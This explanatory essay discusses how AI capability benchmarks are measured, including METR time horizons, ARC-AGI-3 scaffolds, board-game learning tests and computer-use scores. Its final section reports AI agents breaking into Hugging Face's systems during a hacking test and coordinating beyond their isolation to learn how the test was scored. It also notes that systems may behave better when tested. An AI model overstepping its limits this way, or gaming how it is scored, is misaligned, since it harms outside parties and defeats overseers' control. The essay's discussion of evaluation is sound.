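The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so small errors in measuring it can change the horizon substantially. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, the 50% horizon would be about 17 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for this model runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

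By this measure, the IMO is roughly a 90-minute task done six times, not a nine-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

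### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes solves, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that trying twice will usually be enough.

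The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, and it is about ten times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed, although both estimates are too uncertain to establish that reliability had stalled.

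METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer completely.

The people in the comparison weren't fully reliable either. On the two groups of longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, and METR calculates task length from the successful ones. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of patience more than a lack of skill, but a system that succeeds half the time may be closer to these professionals than "50%" suggests.

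### Why long horizons are hard to measure

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a system's 50% horizon, testers need plenty of tasks that are too hard for it. The longest task in the original set took people about 30 hours, and most were far shorter. If a system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is at least a certain length, but not how much longer it is.

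The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for forecasts because METR's trend is expressed as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

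The result also depends on who sets the times. METR's professionals know the field but are new to the project. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI systems' success rates matched what the formula predicted from the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

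METR's larger update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

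### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Olympiad contestants apply years of practice to new problems, whereas a new employee often has to learn how something works by trying it. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that François Chollet began with his grid puzzles, measures this kind of learning with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

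The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions she needs, so it is closer than an olympiad score to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. They set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard scaffold, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best result with the Standard scaffold.

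OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these settings matter. The benchmark's official scaffold threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

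Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with only its own notes. Customers would normally use a model with its memory features switched on, so the higher score is a better guide to what they would get. Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on that same scaffold, which is still a huge improvement.

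A score of 62.7% may also be closer to human level than it sounds. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that this hasn't happened.

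The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. An employee learning how her new office works can't count on any of this. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence, and that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Improving with practice

Epoch AI tests a slower kind of learning with EBR-bench, in which systems repeatedly play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives. A system gets eight practice playthroughs and two scored ones, and its final score is the better of the two. Its underlying model doesn't change between playthroughs, so the system has to learn by keeping useful notes.

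Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models played the game up to 30 times without improving. An expert could achieve 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models achieved far fewer. They repeated the same tactical mistakes and rarely tried new decks of cards, although the choice of deck could double the highest possible score.

By October this was no longer true. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and that other leading models gained two or three. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, the best systems have scored above the median human on average.

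Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists the researcher's reports, notes that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it lets players skip much of the planning that the test is supposed to measure.

Critics could say the ban changes the rules after the fact, since finding a powerful card is a real discovery and the best human player had also used it. But Epoch AI explained what the card allows players to avoid, and checked that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models. It also still plans to run new models with the card allowed, so readers can judge the results with and without the ban.

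The human comparison included only 15 people, all recruited from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and two dropped out early. Outside auditors praised the game but thought the setup held back the models' learning, for instance by letting their notes fill with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to make the models tidy their notes because it considered keeping good notes part of the skill. This seems reasonable for a test of how systems perform without special help, but the scores may understate what a company could achieve with a better note-taking system.

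### Seeing and using space

Both tests largely avoid testing vision. In OpenAI's runs of ARC-AGI-3, the model received each position as text, and Epoch AI chose a card game partly so that weak vision wouldn't affect the results. The olympiad avoids testing it too, since even its geometry problems describe their figures in words.

Greg Burnham describes a simple test of vision in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). He and his colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right. Epoch AI hasn't carefully compared this with human performance, but informal trials suggest that people can complete the task in well under half an hour.

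That result dates from May 2026, so it doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. One piece of furniture is also a very small sample. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. This shows that a model can act on what it sees for a long time, but the game is famous, has many player-written guides, and doesn't require the player to tell apart two nearly identical wooden panels.

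A harder and more useful test would be guiding an unskilled technician through the repair of a factory machine. In August, Epoch AI thought AI systems could not yet do this.

### Using a computer

An AI system that can write a perfect proof may still have trouble booking a train ticket online, which can involve menus, pop-up windows and a form that rejects the date. Computer-use benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 cover tasks like this. Their scores depend on whether partial progress earns credit, so readers should check that first.

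The share of steps a system gets right can be very different from the share of tasks it completes. Suppose each task has ten steps, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only about 60% of the tasks. With 50 steps per task, it will complete about 8%, even though it still gets 95% of the steps right. Partial credit helps researchers see improvement even when a system fails almost every task. Someone who uses a system to pay her suppliers needs to know the share of tasks it completes, because a payment with one wrong digit is still wrong.

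Some evidence suggests that AI models are getting better at using computers. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol operated a computer to win a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But one successful demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed. Burnham suspects that if AI could use computers quickly and reliably, many more people would use it for whole tasks, including those who now use it only through a chat window.

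### Messy work

Benchmarks of office work often remove the parts that make it messy. OpenAI's GDPval draws tasks from a wide range of jobs, but each task comes with the documents the system needs and usually requires a single written document in return. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the release of MirrorCode, Burnham said systems were close to the top score on GDPval, and that this was good evidence they could do self-contained tasks. He thought it would be foolish to conclude that they could replace the people who do those jobs.

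The Remote Labor Index is harder. It uses real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, many of which involve images or other media. People compare the AI's work with work that the customer accepted, and judge whether the customer would probably have been satisfied with the AI's version too. In the podcast, Burnham said that systems weren't even close on most projects. One system, asked to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program, had produced an unrecognisable blob.

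The blob is too old to be evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The method still has value because a person can reject a useless result that would pass an automatic check. A grader who glances at a picture can recognise a complete failure, but may miss faults that a paying customer would notice after a week.

Some researchers test AI systems by giving them a business to run. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin describes a real café where an AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. When he recorded the episode in July, he thought AI still struggled to run a business. A café tests nearly everything the olympiad leaves out, but it is only one case, and it may do badly because of its location.

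Researchers can use data from ordinary workplaces instead of designing a realistic test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is probably because writing code is only one step towards a finished product. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes half as long as before.

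Ramez Naam makes a similar argument about time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work also grew much more slowly than forecasts based on the chart predicted. These data are the most relevant to whether AI can take over AI research. But staff choose which tasks to give AI, and may have chosen harder ones as the models improved. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail.

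### Why ability is so uneven

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had improved the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are comparatively bad at it, so it seems hard to them even where it is easy for a machine.

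The paradox fits a system that can prove olympiad theorems but loses track of the parts of a bookcase. It doesn't explain why AI should be better at programming than at judging philosophical arguments, since evolution prepared people for neither. Wiblin offers a better explanation. Developers can check automatically whether a program works, so they can have a model make many attempts and reward the successful ones. They can't do the same for philosophical arguments, because nobody has an automatic way to check whether one is good. Programming also earns AI companies a great deal of money, which gives them another reason to train for it.

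Strong models have also failed questions that need neither vision nor expert judgement. Burnham reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one primary-school arithmetic problem from GSM8K wrong. When asked how to get to a nearby car wash, some models suggested walking, although the car has to be there too. The newest models may not make either mistake. Burnham compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases, since they mostly come from answering without enough thought. People also get the arithmetic problem wrong, and he has found that such failures are becoming rarer. On SimpleBench, a collection of such questions, models had almost caught up with the average person.

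### Whether the gaps matter

Many of these gaps may be temporary. On the Standard scaffold of ARC-AGI-3, three successive OpenAI models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. On Epoch AI's board game, the finding that AI doesn't learn from practice held for about three months. Kwa and colleagues add that benchmark designers often select tasks because current models fail them, which makes AI look worse relative to people than a fair sample of tasks would.

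Other gaps may matter little in practice. Burnham suspects that a system fooled by a trick question would often notice its mistake during a larger task. Users can also work around a weakness. Epoch AI, for example, gives models with poor vision a text-based tool for finding routes on the game's map. A weakness may also be irrelevant to the work, and most companies would probably still use an excellent programmer who can't follow a furniture manual.

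How far AI lags on messy work depends largely on whether it is improving there as fast as on clean tasks. Suppose the time horizon for messy work is eight times shorter than for clean work. If both horizons double every four months, messy work is three doublings, or one year, behind. If the horizon for messy work doubles every eight months instead, the gap will grow from a factor of 8 to about 23 within a year.

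The evidence conflicts on whether this gap is growing. When Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks in their 2025 study by how messy they were, systems did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both. Naam's data suggest that the gap is growing. His data are more recent and come from real work, while the tasks in the 2025 study were all clean enough for a program to score. That is a reason to give his finding more weight, but a few months of data from a few companies can't settle the question.

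### A recipe for harder tests

Burnham's article also proposes a way to build new tests. Most older tests of reasoning used only text, took an expert a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and covered tasks that experts did better than AI. He thinks that AI has now exhausted this combination, and that test designers have to give up at least one of the four. Each choice has a price:

| What the designer gives up | Example | Price |
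|---|---|---|
| Text only | The furniture manual | A low score may come from poor vision or from poor reasoning |
| Short tasks | Playing a long game repeatedly | Runs cost more, so there are fewer of them, and human comparisons take weeks |
| Easy grading | Entering an AI's work for a research prize | Expert judges are slow and expensive, and often disagree |
| Human superiority | Unsolved mathematics problems | There is no human score to compare with, and some problems may be impossible |

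Visual tests are probably the cheapest choice, since Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting one in a week. Long tasks cost much more. For its board game, Epoch AI paid people $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, or as much as $1,800 per player before bonuses. The fee also has to cover people who give up.

Burnham suggests making human grading affordable by using contests and reviews that already exist. An AI system could submit a paper to a conference, an article to a law journal or a story to a writing competition. His early example is the 2025 IMO, where the coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs. The olympiad therefore lacks the easy grading of the old recipe but keeps its other three parts. However, such events happen only once or twice a year, and their organisers may not want hundreds of AI entries.

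Designers who no longer require humans to outperform the system can use unsolved problems, or they can ask it to make a program run faster or train a better model and keep measuring after it passes the best human result. These improvement tests can stay useful for a long time, but a gain from 51% to 60% is hard to interpret when nobody knows the maximum score or how much the extra 9 points are worth.

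### What a system can do and what it will do

None of these tests measures whether a system stays within its instructions, which is a matter of conduct rather than capability. Conduct is what a system does when it has a choice, including whether it respects limits that get in the way of its goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The attack was impressive as a display of capability, but it was also a serious breach of the limits they had been given.

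An olympiad run doesn't show whether a system is prone to such behaviour, because a system without tools or internet access can do almost nothing except write a proof. A higher score doesn't in itself make misconduct more likely, but a more capable system can do more damage if it ignores the limits set for it.

Conduct is also harder to test than capability, because one correct proof shows that a system can solve a problem, but one well-behaved run doesn't show that it will always behave well. Suppose a system oversteps its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who watches 100 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no violations, while a company that runs a million can expect about 1,000. A system may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures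 doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
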